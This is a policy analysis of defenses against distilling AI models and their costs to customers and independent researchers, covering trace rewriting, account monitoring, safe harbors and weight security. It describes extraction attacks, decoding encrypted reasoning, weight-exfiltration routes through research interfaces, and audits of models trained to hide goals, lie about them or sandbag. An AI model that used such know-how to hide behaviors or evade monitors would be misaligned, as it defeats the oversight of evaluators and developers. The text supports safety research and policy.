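Researchers usually test a defense against one way of copying. In an October 2026 benchmark, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three defenses against three copying methods. The simplest method trains a student model directly on the teacher's answers to a fixed set of prompts. Another, SODA, trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The third, QEDKS, generates its own prompts from templates and asks follow-up questions about earlier answers. The defenses were antidistillation sampling, trace rewriting and DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer so that students learn poorly from its output.

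Each copyist could send 1,000 queries to a teacher with 72 billion parameters. The figures are the students' average accuracy on six tests, in percent:

| Copying method | No defense | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| SODA | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |

The largest loss was 3.5 points, and in two of the nine combinations the student scored slightly higher with the defense. Trace rewriting lowered all three students' scores, but by less than a point each, far from 61.3 percent. Liu and colleagues give no error margins, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

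However, the benchmark doesn't closely resemble a campaign to collect reasoning traces. Four-fifths of its basic prompts came from ordinary conversations, and the students may have had little to gain from the teacher. In a related test with other models, a student trained directly on 100 answers scored 60.7 percent and one trained on 10,000 scored 60.5 percent. Altering extra answers can't hurt a student much if those answers wouldn't have helped it. The results are good evidence that a defense's success in one setting doesn't carry over to others, but weaker evidence that the defense would fail to protect long reasoning traces.

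A provider can also alter its text for the milder purpose of recognizing a copy later. Ma and colleagues had their rewriting model plant unusual associations in the traces, then checked whether a student had picked them up, and they report almost no false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested three other marking methods and found that the marks often didn't survive training. One detector gave a p-value of about 0.00000003 for a QEDKS student trained on marked answers, and almost exactly the same value for one trained on unmarked answers. A provider relying on this detector would have wrongly concluded, with high confidence, that the second student had also been trained on marked answers.

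### What honest customers receive

Defenders can reply that final answers need not change. TraceGuard leaves them alone, and Ullah and Khojasteh guarantee the same for a classifier's top choice. They adapted antidistillation sampling to classifiers and found that it failed their own test. On one set of images it cost the original 12.2 points and the copy only 5.9. Their remedy limits λ separately for each input. The top class t stays ahead of a rival class j as long as

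λ (Δ(j) − Δ(t)) < log p(t) − log p(j)

so the provider can calculate the largest safe λ before it replies. With this limit, copies lost between 13 and 30 points on three sets of images while the original's top answers stayed exactly the same. A copyist could still ignore the probabilities and train on the top answers alone.

This guarantee is enough for customers who read only the top answer. But a hospital that sends every uncertain scan to a doctor also relies on the probabilities. An altered classifier might report a near tie where the original was almost certain, so the doctor would review some scans unnecessarily.

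The reply is weaker for reasoning traces. Customers who want only the answer don't need a trace, so a provider could protect itself just as well by leaving it out. Other customers read the trace to check the answer or understand how the model reached it. An altered trace could mislead them, whereas if they received no trace, they would at least know that the evidence was missing.

TraceGuard is the clearest example. It deletes sentences that, according to Hartman and colleagues, add nothing to the substance of the solution, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". A programmer deciding whether to trust a piece of code would want to see that sign of doubt. Deleting it makes the reasoning look more certain than it was.

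The experiments measured the accuracy of teachers and students and some properties of the text. Hartman and colleagues also had a language model rate the traces, and it rated those from antidistillation sampling much lower than those from TraceGuard. It is plausible to infer from these results that altered traces would make customers trust a model less, or make monitors miss more misbehavior, but the experiments didn't measure either effect. Researchers could test the effect on monitors by taking traces in which a model is known to have cheated, altering half of them, and comparing how often monitors notice the cheating in each half.

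The methods also differ in what an external evaluator can examine. A provider that rewrites a finished trace or deletes sentences from it still has the original, which it can monitor and show to an evaluator in confidence. Antidistillation sampling leaves no unaltered original, because the model generates the altered tokens as it reasons and continues from them, so even the provider's own monitor has to work from the altered trace.

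### Altering only suspected copyists' answers

A provider could alter only the answers it sends to accounts it suspects of copying, so most customers would still get unaltered answers. This has an advantage over closing the accounts, because a banned copier soon opens new ones, while one who doesn't notice the changes wastes time and money training on bad data.

Whether this is fair depends on how often the provider suspects the wrong people. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to copyists, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest accounts. It would flag 900 copyists and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten of the people receiving altered answers would be honest. Even if the detector wrongly flagged only one honest account in a thousand, about half of the people it flagged would be honest.

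Liu and colleagues' results suggest that detection is hardest where it would be most useful. Two of their three detectors caught every batch of QEDKS's queries, which follow recognizable templates. No detector caught more than 5 percent of the batches used for direct training on natural-looking prompts. QEDKS was also the only copying method that antidistillation sampling noticeably weakened, so in this benchmark the sampling would have worked mainly against a copyist whom the provider could have blocked. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because the researchers measured them on only four batches of honest queries. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would have a one in sixteen chance of flagging none of the four.

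A customer who is wrongly flagged may never learn that their answers were altered, so they have less chance to appeal than if their account had been blocked. External evaluators and academic researchers are especially likely to be flagged by mistake, because they often send large batches of unusual prompts. Altering their answers would corrupt their findings about the model without their knowledge. The provider could exempt evaluators who register, but it would then know which accounts to treat well during a test.

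None of these studies names a provider that has confirmed altering its output to spoil copies. Javaheri and colleagues, who shared their results with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before publication, mention only the summaries as a defense in use on those companies' models, and say that the final answers come back unchanged. This is indirect evidence that the companies don't alter answers, and they may still treat suspicious accounts differently. A provider that altered answers would have reason to keep quiet, since the defense works best on copyists who don't know about it. An outsider could test for it by sending the same difficult prompts from an ordinary account and from one that imitates a copyist, then comparing the answers, but the second account might be banned.

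## Monitoring customers and restricting independent research

A provider must distinguish people who are copying its model from other customers before it can block them, close their accounts or alter the answers they receive. Providers do this by monitoring how customers use their models and checking who they are. They also forbid copying in their contracts. Many independent researchers use the same kind of account as other customers, and their work can look like copying or break the same contract terms. A researcher may therefore lose access, or risk a lawsuit, for trying to find faults in a model.

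### How providers find copyists

A single request rarely shows that its sender is trying to copy a model. Anthropic published an example prompt, modeled on those from the campaigns it reported in February 2026, that instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt. The pattern became clear when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the common methods of collecting reasoning traces all have harmless uses too, which makes detection difficult.

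Providers therefore look for connections between accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. It also compared IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and request metadata, the information sent with a request besides its text. It used the metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so copyists there buy it from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copyists' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closes one account, another replaces it. Closing a whole network is more effective, but it also cuts off the unrelated customers, some of whom may not know how their reseller gets access.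 Because of the regional ban, honest researchers in China may have to use the same resellers to study Claude, which makes them look like copyists.

Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and says that industry partners had seen some of the same operators on their own platforms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum, as Urwin reported in *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (2026). Sharing makes it harder for a banned copyist to start again elsewhere, but it can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly lists a researcher's network or payment details, several others may become suspicious at once, and the researcher may never learn why.

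### What Anthropic's 90 to 99 percent measures

In October 2026 Anthropic announced early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by "around 90 to 99 percent". The methods combined classifiers, restrictions on encrypted reasoning, and faster enforcement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers work in two stages to identify requests meant to retrieve hidden reasoning. Users who keep making such requests face tighter usage limits and may lose access. Anthropic says it has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began.

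Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of two stages in a related system that screens for dangerous requests. A classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes anything doubtful to a slower, more accurate one, which decides whether to block it. The first classifier can therefore be overcautious. If it flagged 5 percent of honest requests and the second cleared 98 percent of those, the system would block 0.1 percent of honest requests.

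The API checks for changes to the conversation before a block of reasoning, because a user could otherwise make changes that get Claude to decrypt the block and print it. Anthropic first applied this check to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 it covers every account. On several recent models, only the account that produced a block, or one linked to it, can use the block, so someone copying a model who loses an account can't continue with the same blocks from an unlinked account. This also protects customers, because strangers can no longer use the reasoning in a leaked transcript.

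The percentage covers only hidden reasoning, and ordinary answers are also useful to a copyist. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower". This is the same claim as the percentage, because a tenfold fall is 90 percent and a hundredfold fall is 99 percent.

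Radar Digital adds that the figure rests on Anthropic's own estimates of how much reasoning distillers extracted. Those estimates can miss extraction by methods the company hasn't recognized. If distillers used to extract a billion tokens a month and Anthropic now detects 10 million, it would estimate a fall of 99 percent. If another 90 million went undetected, the true fall would be 90 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new defenses, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last.

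Even a real fall of 99 percent might not protect the model's abilities by the same amount. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defense probably won't work if it leaves enough information to reconstruct approximate reasoning. They suggest judging requests in batches, because a copyist needs many answers and a batch can show a pattern that a single request doesn't. This approach is promising but difficult, since detectors in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues missed nearly all batches of natural-looking prompts.

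### How rare errors add up

Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block less than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, a share known as the false-positive rate. The effect of that rate depends on how common copying is. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, and its classifier catches 95 percent of copying requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest ones. All the figures in the table are invented except the false-positive rate, which is the upper limit Anthropic gives.

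| Copying requests per day | Copying requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Honest share of all flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,999 | 91% |

As the defenses drive copyists away, the number of false alarms hardly changes, so honest customers make up a growing share of the people affected. A provider that counted only blocked requests could mistake these false alarms for continuing attacks.

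Heavy users are more likely to lose their accounts because of false alarms. Suppose the provider closes an account after three flagged requests, and each honest request has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being flagged. A customer who sends 100 honest requests has less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of losing the account, while a researcher who sends 5,000 has about an 88 percent chance. The provider could avoid this by using the share of an account's requests that are flagged instead of the number.

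An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose safety researchers send 10,000 of the 10 million requests, and the classifier wrongly blocks half of them because they resemble extraction attempts. That adds 5,000 errors, or 0.05 percent of all requests. The provider could truthfully report an error rate below 0.1 percent while making the researchers' work almost impossible. Reporting a separate error rate for researchers with confirmed identities would reveal the problem.

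Customers may also have to pay for requests that are wrongly blocked. Radar Digital reports that since September 24 Anthropic has charged for certain requests that it blocks before Claude answers, including suspected distillation. The reported charges apply in categories where Anthropic measures a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. Charging makes repeated testing of the classifier expensive, both for someone trying to copy the model and for a researcher measuring how often the classifier makes mistakes.

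### What monitoring costs in privacy

To link accounts to each other, a provider has to analyze what customers ask, when they ask it, how they pay and where they connect from. Prompts can contain business plans, medical questions or unpublished research. If Anthropic can use metadata to identify individual DeepSeek employees, a provider could use similar data to identify a journalist or academic who is testing its model for faults. A provider could limit this risk by letting only its security staff trace accounts to people and by recording each search for an outside auditor to check.

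Identity checks collect even more data. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *We need to talk about org verification*, a customer objected to the company's use of Persona, a firm that verifies people's identities using a government ID and a face scan. The customer wrote that Persona keeps face scans for up to three years, and presumed that it keeps IDs indefinitely. The customer also pointed to a Persona feature that lets its clients retrieve a person's ID data. OpenAI could use this feature, but its existence isn't evidence that OpenAI does.

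Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, since each account needs a document and a face. A well-funded group trying to copy a model can still pay real people to register. The checks are a greater obstacle for a student without an accepted document, or for a researcher who wants to stay anonymous while investigating a powerful company. A provider could reduce the harm by storing only the result of the check and deleting the document.

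### Research that resembles copying

Measuring how often a model fails takes many automated queries. Finding a jailbreak takes strange prompts, and testing whether a provider treats customers differently takes several accounts. All three are also signs of a copying campaign. In their study of encrypted reasoning, Panfilov and colleagues decoded hundreds of thousands of blocks using the same kind of method as an attacker, so it would probably have been very hard for a classifier to distinguish their work from an attack.

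Restrictions on reasoning can spoil an experiment even when the researcher still has an account. Suppose a model deletes a file halfway through a task, and a researcher wants to know whether an earlier message caused it. The researcher could change that message and run the rest again. But on models with the new check, Anthropic's API either returns an error or, if the researcher chooses, discards the affected reasoning. If it discards the reasoning, the new run differs from the original in two ways, and the researcher can't tell whether the changed message or the missing reasoning affected the result. Removing the reasoning from both runs would make the comparison fair, but the model would no longer be working as it did when it deleted the file.

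Anthropic may also discard reasoning from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. The request still succeeds, but the model answers without that reasoning. Someone trying to reproduce a banned researcher's work could therefore get different results.

In June 2026 Anthropic briefly went further, with hidden measures against people who use Claude to develop competing models. In an announcement that Willison (2026) quoted on his programming blog, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 would become less effective at such work without telling the user. It planned to do this by changing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to steer its behavior, or using a small amount of extra training. It expected to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The hidden measures were not meant to spoil copies, since Anthropic's measures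 against distillation were visible, but they could have misled an evaluator in the same way. An evaluator measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research might have recorded an artificially low score and concluded that the model was less dangerous than it was.

Anthropic soon reversed the decision, according to another post by Willison (2026). It would instead visibly route flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and give API customers a reason. The company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, and that hidden ones had let it release the model quickly with few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. The reversal matters for research because it lets evaluators see which answers came from the older model and exclude them from their results.

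### What the contracts forbid

Providers' terms of service commonly ban using a model's outputs to train a competing model. They also commonly ban reverse engineering, which means trying to work out how the service operates internally. That ban can cover much of what auditors do, such as estimating a model's size or testing whether the provider has changed it. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission when they extracted parts of its models, but a researcher without permission has to guess whether the company would object.

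In September 2024, Ars Technica reported in *Ban warnings fly as users dare to probe the "thoughts" of OpenAI's latest model* that OpenAI had emailed people who asked its new o1 model about its hidden reasoning, telling them to stop or risk losing access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who ran programs at Mozilla that reward people for finding flaws in AI models, complained that the policy hindered his safety research. Some users said they got a warning just for mentioning the model's "reasoning trace". Their accounts don't show how OpenAI chose whom to warn, but people who believe a rule is this broad can be discouraged from asking harmless questions.

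Definitions of illicit copying differ in ways that matter to researchers. CNAS (2026) limits "adversarial distillation" to unauthorized extraction at scale that helps develop models for a foreign adversary. OpenAI defines it as the systematic and unauthorized use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another model. An American university that trains a small model on GPT's answers to study how errors spread would fall outside the CNAS definition but could fall within OpenAI's. In a memo quoted by The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses and objected to "imitation frontier AI models". A small student model for research would hardly fit that description, so a contract that used the memo's narrower wording would restrict research less.

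### Safe harbors and flaw disclosure

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to give independent safety researchers a legal and a technical safe harbor. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor protects their accounts from suspension. To avoid choosing their own critics, companies could let universities or other trusted bodies decide which researchers qualify, and could give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Longpre and colleagues argued that the companies' own research access programs were a poor substitute because they were limited in size and controlled by the companies.

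Some companies already offered researchers partial protection. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Cohere, a Canadian developer, permitted adversarial testing. Anthropic and Meta had legal safe harbors but reserved the right to decide who had acted in good faith, so a researcher whose findings embarrass either company can't rely much on its promise. A promise not to sue also doesn't prevent a company from closing a researcher's account.

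In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its clients can adopt. It includes limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service but applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher testing a shop's chatbot could therefore have the shop's permission and still break the rules of the company that supplies the model.

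Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. Many companies pay for reports of security bugs, but these programs often exclude bad behavior by the model itself. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's answers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broader disclosure programs with legal protection, and a way to send each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

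The flaw in encrypted reasoning affected three companies at once, which shows why coordination would help. A shared reporting system might have made Matthew Green's warning harder to dismiss and given all three companies the same deadline. It would also have had to keep reports confidential until that deadline, because the details would have been just as useful to the attackers.

### AI research and anti-circumvention law

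American researchers face another legal risk that company policies only partly remove. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption covers good-faith security research, but it doesn't clearly cover bypassing a model's safeguards to study racial bias.

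In 2024 the Librarian rejected a proposed exemption for research into bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. The Register had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their online platforms rather than from section 1201. That is largely right about account bans, since an exemption from copyright law can't force a company to keep a customer. But the rejection left researchers without the legal certainty they had asked for. They still depend on each company's promise not to sue, which is easier to change than a law.

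### Whether copyists would use the exemption

Providers can reply that copyists would pose as researchers. Anthropic reports that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programs and startup organizations, and it has tightened verification for all three. Exempting anyone who claims to be a researcher would make this problem worse.

The objection is much weaker against a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers. A copyist who uses fake accounts isn't relying on that promise, and the company can decide after the fact whether someone qualifies. By then it can distinguish a researcher who has a report, a record of the tests and evidence of having told the company about the flaw from a copyist who has built a competing model. The company therefore loses little by making the promise, provided that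 someone independent settles disputes about good faith.

Protecting accounts is riskier because a later review can't take back answers that a copyist has already collected. Vetting and a limit on volume both help. If each exempt account could collect 10 million tokens, a network of 20,000 accounts could collect 200 billion, about 31 times the dataset DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Matching that dataset would take 640 accounts, and getting 640 false researchers past checks by real universities would be hard. If reviewers also examined a random 1 percent of exempt accounts each month, their chance of missing all 640 in the first month would be 0.99⁶⁴⁰, or about 0.2 percent.

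A limit on volume won't stop every copyist, since Zhang and colleagues improved a small student model with only 10,000 examples. Whether the answers copyists can still collect matter depends on how much they add to what is available elsewhere. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add new restrictions. A few thousand more answers from an ordinary model would make little difference, but if a model has a new and dangerous ability, its provider has a good case for a lower limit and closer supervision.

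Vetting takes time, favors people at well-known institutions, and lets the provider see which accounts to treat well. Researchers without a university affiliation could qualify through a professional body or by having already published flaw reports. To protect researchers' privacy, the vetting body could give the provider a code for each researcher instead of a name, and keep the identity on record in case of abuse. The provider would still know that the account belonged to an evaluator, so some tests have to run from ordinary accounts, with a review if the provider closes them.

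Research on distillation is the hardest to exempt because the researcher does the same thing as someone copying the model. A safe harbor that excluded all training on a model's outputs would not protect studies like that of Javaheri and colleagues, which test whether defenses against distillation work. It could instead allow researchers to train small student models if they share their results with the provider before publishing and don't release or sell the models.

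## Locking up the weights and limiting inspection

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the provider's interface, so none of the limits on customers apply. Developers therefore keep few copies of the weights, give few people access to them and control which programs can read them. White-box evaluation also requires access to the weights, so these precautions can keep out evaluators as well as thieves.

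### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), draws on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and proposes five security levels. Each level adds measures to those of the level below and aims to stop stronger attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the ways it protects the weights |
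|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption; a record of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies; approved interfaces only |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; secure enclaves |
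| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No network connection at all, except for copies that serve customers |

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, over 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and data center operators, are now working on a standard for it. Some developers may have much further to go. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, said weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which even SL2 rules out.

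RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach from weights to know-how about building models. It lists 44 routes of attack and proposes five more security levels. Some of this know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so an evaluator with no way to take a terabyte of weights could still leak a valuable idea, perhaps without meaning to.

### Which precautions get in an evaluator's way

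Encryption and locked doors barely hinder an evaluator. The conflict starts at SL3, which has to stop insiders as well as outsiders. RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with limits on what they can take out. No more than 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to make copies. Some of the experts wanted far fewer, in the low tens. SL3 also bars every third-party service from having the weights, so an evaluator can't run the model on its own computers.

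Anyone who works with the weights at SL3 must use a restricted interface. The tightest of the three kinds RAND describes offers only functions that the security team has approved. Customers can send text and receive tokens. Trusted researchers can also input lists of numbers instead of words, read the final layer's outputs, and compute gradients to see how each part of the input affected those outputs. This access is enough for the gradient-guided search for jailbreaks described earlier, but it doesn't include the layers in between, where an evaluator might look for signs that the model represents a statement as false.

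This interface also prevents researchers from running the model with loss functions of their choice, a common research tool. A loss function is the formula that measures a model's error during training. RAND warns that an engineer who can run the model with any loss function and see the result can easily extract the weights. For example, a formula that can use any number in the model could return one weight at a time.

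A looser interface lets researchers run any code they like on a secure server but limits how much data comes out. RAND gives the example of a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. Suppose the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A less precise but still usable copy at 4 bits each would fill 250 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need almost 21 years to take that out, but 50 working together, or one hacker with all 50 accounts, would need five months. The quota is therefore safe only with a second limit on the combined output of all accounts. RAND suggests keeping that total below 1 percent of the weights a year, which is far less than 50 full quotas.

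Such a limit would mostly be an inconvenience to an evaluator, who could still do a lot within it. If a layer produces 4,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, 1 gigabyte holds that layer's activations for 125,000 tokens. Most of the data can also stay on the server, because the evaluator can train a classifier there and take out only the classifier, which is about 8 kilobytes, and its test scores.

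The third kind of interface is an isolated room. Researchers can do anything with the weights there, but no electronic devices may enter or leave. This suits the most unusual experiments, but it is expensive and hard to scale, and evaluators would have to travel to the developer.

RAND acknowledges that popular software for interpretability research, which studies how a model computes its outputs, fits none of these interfaces because it gives its user the full weights. Other SL3 rules would also slow evaluators down. Programs that access the weights should contain as little outside code as possible, and that code should be well established, which rules out an evaluator's newest research tool. Sensitive actions need a security review first, which can take a while. Very capable models should also have no separate interface that bypasses the usual limits and monitoring, so an evaluator who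 wants the safety filters switched off would need an arrangement that keeps the monitoring on.

White-box evaluation is still possible despite this. A developer's own researchers have to study the model too, so the developer needs to build at least one of these interfaces anyway. Letting an evaluator use it takes much less work than building one from scratch.

### What inspection finds that questions miss

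Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing can't support a rigorous audit. Evaluators tend to try the inputs they already suspect, and they can misjudge why a model gave an answer, because several causes can produce the same output. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a particular phrase that makes it behave differently. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is five tokens long, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers. Evaluators won't find the right one by guessing, but with access to gradients they can at least search in a promising direction.

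That argument is sound, but it shows only what deeper access could achieve. To test this in practice, researchers plant a secret in a model and see who can find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports one such exercise with four teams. The three teams that had the weights found the planted objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, didn't. But the three successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show that the weights made the difference. Luck may also have played a part, since only one team was limited to queries.

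Later, larger experiments have been less favorable to white-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and taught them not to admit to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right, and ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and set of tools.

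| Tools the investigator had, besides ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many versions | 58.0 |
| Having the model write the user's next message, in many versions | 53.2 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, in many versions | 51.6 |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3 |

The three best tools were all black-box. They used a variety of prompts written by a second AI model, and without those prompts they did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 percent to 46.9 percent on models that the researchers had trained with documents describing the behavior and with the weaker of two methods for teaching secrecy. They made almost no difference on models that had learned the behavior from example conversations.

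Part of the problem was the investigator, Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone, but the investigator neglected them, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from it. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when they ran the experiment. A stronger investigator might make better use of activations, but it might also ask better questions, so the gap could widen or narrow.

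These results also do little to support giving evaluators only an ordinary customer account. To have a model continue raw text or write the user's message, an evaluator must control the hidden markers that separate the speakers in a conversation, which isn't possible when the interface adds them automatically. An evaluator with only a standard chat API may therefore be unable to use the best "black-box" tools in the experiment.

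Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked in *Pando* when white-box tools should help. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model received ten facts but used only one to four of them, following a rule that the auditor didn't know. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident but false one. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

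When a model gave truthful explanations, questioning it worked at least as well as every white-box tool. When the explanation was missing or false, gradient-based methods raised the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Three other popular methods for reading a model's internals did not reliably help. The researchers think the gradient-based methods did better because they show which facts affect the decision, while the other tools mostly showed which facts the model had processed.

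Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what white-box tools can add. Let Y be the model's decision about a new case X, D the decisions the auditor has already seen, V the model's explanation and W the white-box evidence. For an ideal auditor,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the explanation gives the whole rule, W reveals nothing new, I is zero and so is the gain. The formula is less useful for predicting how large a gain will be. A gain of 5 points needs I to be at least 0.005, and a coin toss carries 0.69 on the same scale, so even a little new information leaves room for a worthwhile improvement.

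The benefit of looking inside a model therefore depends on how much the model reveals in what it says. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found the same pattern in another set of models with planted biases. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often a black-box audit succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79. This is a problem for this whole line of research, because researchers decide how much their test models reveal. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether tools that help find planted behaviors also help find those that arise naturally.

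The case for deeper access is stronger when that access lets evaluators change the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that questioning failed to identify models that hid their abilities. Reading activations worked better but raised false alarms, and brief fine-tuning worked best, though it was not reliable either. Charnock and colleagues also cite a study of open models by Che and colleagues (2025), which found that attacks that alter a model's activations or weights can reveal dangerous abilities that prompts miss.

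Tests of this kind matter most to a developer that worries about theft. A thief who has the weights will fine-tune the model, so a test that only sends prompts can badly underestimate what the stolen model could do. To decide how well to guard the model, the developer needs to know what it can do after tampering.

### What evaluators ask for and what they get

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access that also cover documents and time, because terms such as "white-box access" leave these out. They match the levels to three standards in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term.

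| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, full reasoning, versions without refusals, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log probabilities, filter responses | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 | State of the art |
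| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and training with any loss function | Also full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 | More innovative |

The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own reading, and they say others may interpret it differently. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a big jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 today without significant security risks. Even AL1 provides far more than a customer gets, including the model's raw reasoning and a version that doesn't refuse requests.

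AL3 conflicts with RAND's advice. It lets an evaluator train the model with any loss function, which RAND considers an easy way to extract the weights. A developer could resolve the conflict by letting the evaluator choose from a list of approved functions, or by reviewing each new function before it runs. Both options take time, and evaluators are usually short of it.

In practice, evaluators have had much less than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems. They can run existing tests but usually lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

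Deeper access to a model can make up for some lost time, but more documents help little if the evaluator has no time to read them. An evaluator who can only read the model's answers would need several thousand tries to tell with any confidence whether it starts a forbidden answer once in 1,000 tries or once in 10,000. With log probabilities, the evaluator could tell after a single request, at least if the forbidden answer always begins with the same token and the model doesn't reason first.

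The depth of access has varied too. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses. When METR tested an OpenAI model, it received only a statement that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and it couldn't check that statement. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They worked from public information, so they could have missed private arrangements.

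### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Every evaluator adds accounts, computers and people, and an attacker needs only one of them to fail. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND study, lists "vendors with access to information" among the ways to attack an AI company.

The best-known leak began in February 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its new language model, LLaMA, to help their research. The complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes this and several other incidents in a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank.

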